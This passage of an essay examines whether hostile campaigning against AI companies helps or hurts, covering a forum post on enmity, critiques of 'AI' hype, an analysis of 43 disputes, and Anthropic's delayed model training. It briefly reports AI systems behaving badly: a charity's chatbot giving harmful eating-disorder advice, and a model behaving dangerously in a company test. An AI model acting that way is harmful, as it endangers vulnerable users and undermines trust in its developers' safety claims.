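Pi and colleagues give an example of an organisation that wrongly suspected its accuser. When a user complained that a chatbot run by NEDA, an American eating disorders charity, had given harmful advice, a NEDA vice-president accused her of making it up. The charity acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and confirming evidence, then shut the chatbot down. A charity has no shareholders, so it is at least plausible that the vice-president trusted her own organisation too much.

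### Whether talk of enemies is dangerous

Some people who share the critics' fears about AI think hostile talk adds to the danger. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, describes a causal chain from promoting enmity to conflict to catastrophe. It distinguishes conflict, in which people may still be looking for an outcome that suits both sides, from enmity, in which they generally aren't.

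Promoting enmity here means drawing attention to it in ways that make it more likely. In the post's examples, someone who is asked in private whether two leaders hate each other and answers "I'm not sure" isn't promoting enmity. Telling a few of the leaders' colleagues that the two hate each other is a weak form of it. Announcing on social media that one leader wants to destroy the other is a strong form, even if the speaker believes it.

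In the main public example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, told Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The post's author was struck that hardly anyone, even among those who disagreed with the remark, objected to the effect it might have.

The link from enmity to conflict is plausible wherever rivals need to trust each other. In an assurance game, two AI companies will both slow down only if each thinks the other probably will, and hearing that a rival's leader hates you makes that seem less likely. The link from conflict to catastrophe is weaker, since executives who loathe each other usually just end up in court. It holds only if AI is so dangerous that a failure to cooperate could itself be disastrous, which many of the post's readers believe but many other people don't. The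 author expects hostile talk to increase the risk overall but doesn't argue for that.

The replies raise several objections:

- **One-sided enmity invites exploitation.** If one group treats another as an enemy and the second doesn't respond in kind, the second may do worse than if it had. One commenter adds that fighting back gives the aggressor a reason to negotiate. This is the logic of tit-for-tat, and it goes wrong in the same way if the "aggressor" only made a mistake.
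- **Anger doesn't require a charge of malice.** People can rouse others by pointing to a company's negligence. One commenter suggests that "mass manslaughterer" is more accurate than "mass murderer". The legal distinction is apt, since the *Model Penal Code* treats reckless killing as manslaughter, but both phrases condemn the person and not just the act.
- **Silence can mislead.** According to one commenter, the relationship between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, very likely goes beyond ordinary competition. Officials who design a voluntary agreement that depends on the two men cooperating ought to know this.
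- **Politeness can look insincere.** If campaigners can't call people enemies for doing something that might kill everyone, the public may doubt that they believe it.

The third objection is the strongest, because the information is useful. But one can give it to officials without inflaming anyone, by advising them not to rely on a voluntary agreement between these two companies and explaining which past attempts at cooperation have failed. The fourth is a guess about onlookers, and another commenter makes the opposite guess, that AI researchers who hear themselves called evil will stop listening. The experiments on extreme protest suggest that this commenter is closer to the truth, though none tested AI researchers.

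In one exchange, a commenter worries that people who are called murderers may come to see themselves as bad and behave worse, and that others who might have persuaded them will assume they can't be persuaded. The second worry has better support, because the recruiters preferred not to discuss disputes with people they thought disagreeable.

### Anger at "AI" as a single thing

Another problem is that some campaigners don't say what they are angry about. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, point out that "AI" can refer to a chatbot, a climate model, a data centre or a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Posters at protests have shown Terminators, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that treating all these as one thing makes AI seem like a single powerful agent, which is how the companies like to present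 it.

Their best example is climate change. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". But the systems most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive ones, and the large language models behind the boom in data centres use far more energy. A campaigner who attacks "AI" lumps the two together, as Huang does, and so has to explain why she is against climate research. She can avoid this by attacking a particular gas-powered data centre instead.

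When the target is vague, hostility also spreads to more people. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal. In Amsterdam, activists threw balloons full of acid at a data centre under construction. In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home. Writers have lost book deals and jobs because readers suspected them of using AI, and Luccioni and LaCroix report that this has disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors. Most of these writers have nothing to do with AI companies, and some probably never used AI.

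Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cultivate fear of catastrophe because a product that could end civilisation sounds valuable, and because distant dangers distract the public from pollution, surveillance and lost jobs. These motives probably don't fully explain the warnings. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have given them too, and Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. A company can profit from a warning that its leaders believe, and the profit has no bearing on whether the warning is correct.

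Anthropic's share price shows how little such evidence can settle. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model to improve its safety, and the shares rose by about 7%, adding some $70 billion to a value of around $1 trillion. Luccioni and LaCroix could take this as proof that alarm sells, while critics could argue that it proves investors don't punish delay, which would undermine the defence that competition prevents companies from slowing down. But Nolan reports that rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated that weekend, so investors may just have thought that the company had made an impressive advance.

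People who agree that the industry benefits from hype still disagree about the remedy. Luccioni and LaCroix want better public understanding of the technology, stricter accountability and better use of existing laws. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, reject education as the answer. They argue that hype, even if it were accurate, would do harm by helping the industry gather power and resources. They recommend contesting the legitimacy of the people who promote AI and building collective power to pursue alternatives.

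Research on partisans gives the campaigners' case some support, since correcting people's beliefs often did little to change their attitudes. But AI companies sometimes make statements against their own interest, such as admitting that a model behaved dangerously in a test. If campaigners persuade the public to believe nothing these companies say, people may ignore those admissions too.

### What has changed so far

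Pi and colleagues analysed 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. The results depended heavily on circumstances:

| Dispute | Circumstances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for British exam grades, 2020 | Obvious harm to students, and teachers could grade them instead | The government withdrew it within the year |
| Anthropic's use of copyrighted work | Well-documented harm, and a court could enforce the law | Compensation, and destruction of pirated data |
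| Clearview AI's use of Europeans' data | Well-documented harm, but the company has no base in Europe | It has largely avoided paying its fines |
| Google's Project Maven, for the American military | Employees protested | Google ended its involvement |
| Google's Project Nimbus, for the Israeli government | Employees protested, but the contract forbids Google to withdraw | The project continues |
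| Open letter asking for a pause in AI development | Wide publicity, but the harm lay in the future | Little or no change |

The disputes that ended fastest combined an obvious harm, a clear culprit and a cheap alternative. Publicity helped but couldn't replace these, as one would expect if companies mostly respond to incentives. Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk have none of the three advantages. Pi and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may work better to collect evidence and win procedural safeguards before demanding withdrawal. This advice will be hard to accept for anyone who expects the first clear harm to be a catastrophe.

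Pi and colleagues classified disputes by who protested, what they protested and how, but didn't compare hostile protests with polite ones. They also chose disputes that had attracted public attention, so they may have missed companies that quietly conceded after receiving a private letter.

Anthropic's delay is the recent case most tempting to credit to hostility. It came 12 days after the statement and 11 days after more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters. Amodei put off training the next model by at least six weeks and said the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week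 delay cuts the lead by nearly half.

Amodei called the delay proactive, meaning that no security incident had caused it. That doesn't rule out that critics influenced it, and Nolan presents the proposed waiting period as an answer to some of their concerns. But Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, and the company had been moving dozens of staff to safety work for months, so the statement can't have caused those changes. It may have affected the timing or length of the delay, or had no effect. Critics had been both polite and scathing all autumn, so the delay isn't evidence that either tone worked better.

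Reactions to Amodei's essay show how far tone and substance can vary independently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, commends Amodei for publishing his views and calls the essay a step in the right direction. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Amodei's promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's promise to an offer to slow down to 85.

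Yet both think the essay falls far short. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Häggström wants to stop AI development. He also has a point about the numbers. If self-improvement runs through six more generations of models, as he supposes, waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add between 360 and 540.

Häggström scorns a promise, which makes this harsh criticism and not a hostile tactic. Lifland's version may still be more useful to someone at Anthropic, because it isolates a disagreement that Amodei could answer, about whether any country can make the risks very small without international coordination. The November statement is less useful in this respect because it ends with a call to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", and the company could not easily satisfy that objection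 by changing a particular policy. The protesters outside its headquarters at least demanded something specific, a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Critics have also appealed to the companies' staff. In October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. This is pressure without hostility, but it could backfire if only some of them listen. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a model that had failed a safety test, and a project stops if 15% of the researchers refuse. The 200 can stop it if they all stay, but if 80 leave, the remaining 120 make up only 13% of the researchers and can't. If all 200 leave together, the company loses a fifth of its researchers, which might itself delay its work. The advice therefore works best for people who can coordinate. Resignations like Coxon's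 may also attract enough attention to outweigh the lost influence inside the company.

The largest changes have come in a more ordinary dispute, over data centres. Luccioni and LaCroix report that San Francisco, New York State, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction, and polls find that most Americans oppose building more. Residents complained about land, water and the electricity grid. They had a particular building to object to and an authority that could refuse a permit, and they didn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant them harm. The polls can't distinguish people persuaded by a neighbour's petition from those impressed by the acid balloons, or count people who would have joined the opposition if nobody had thrown balloons.
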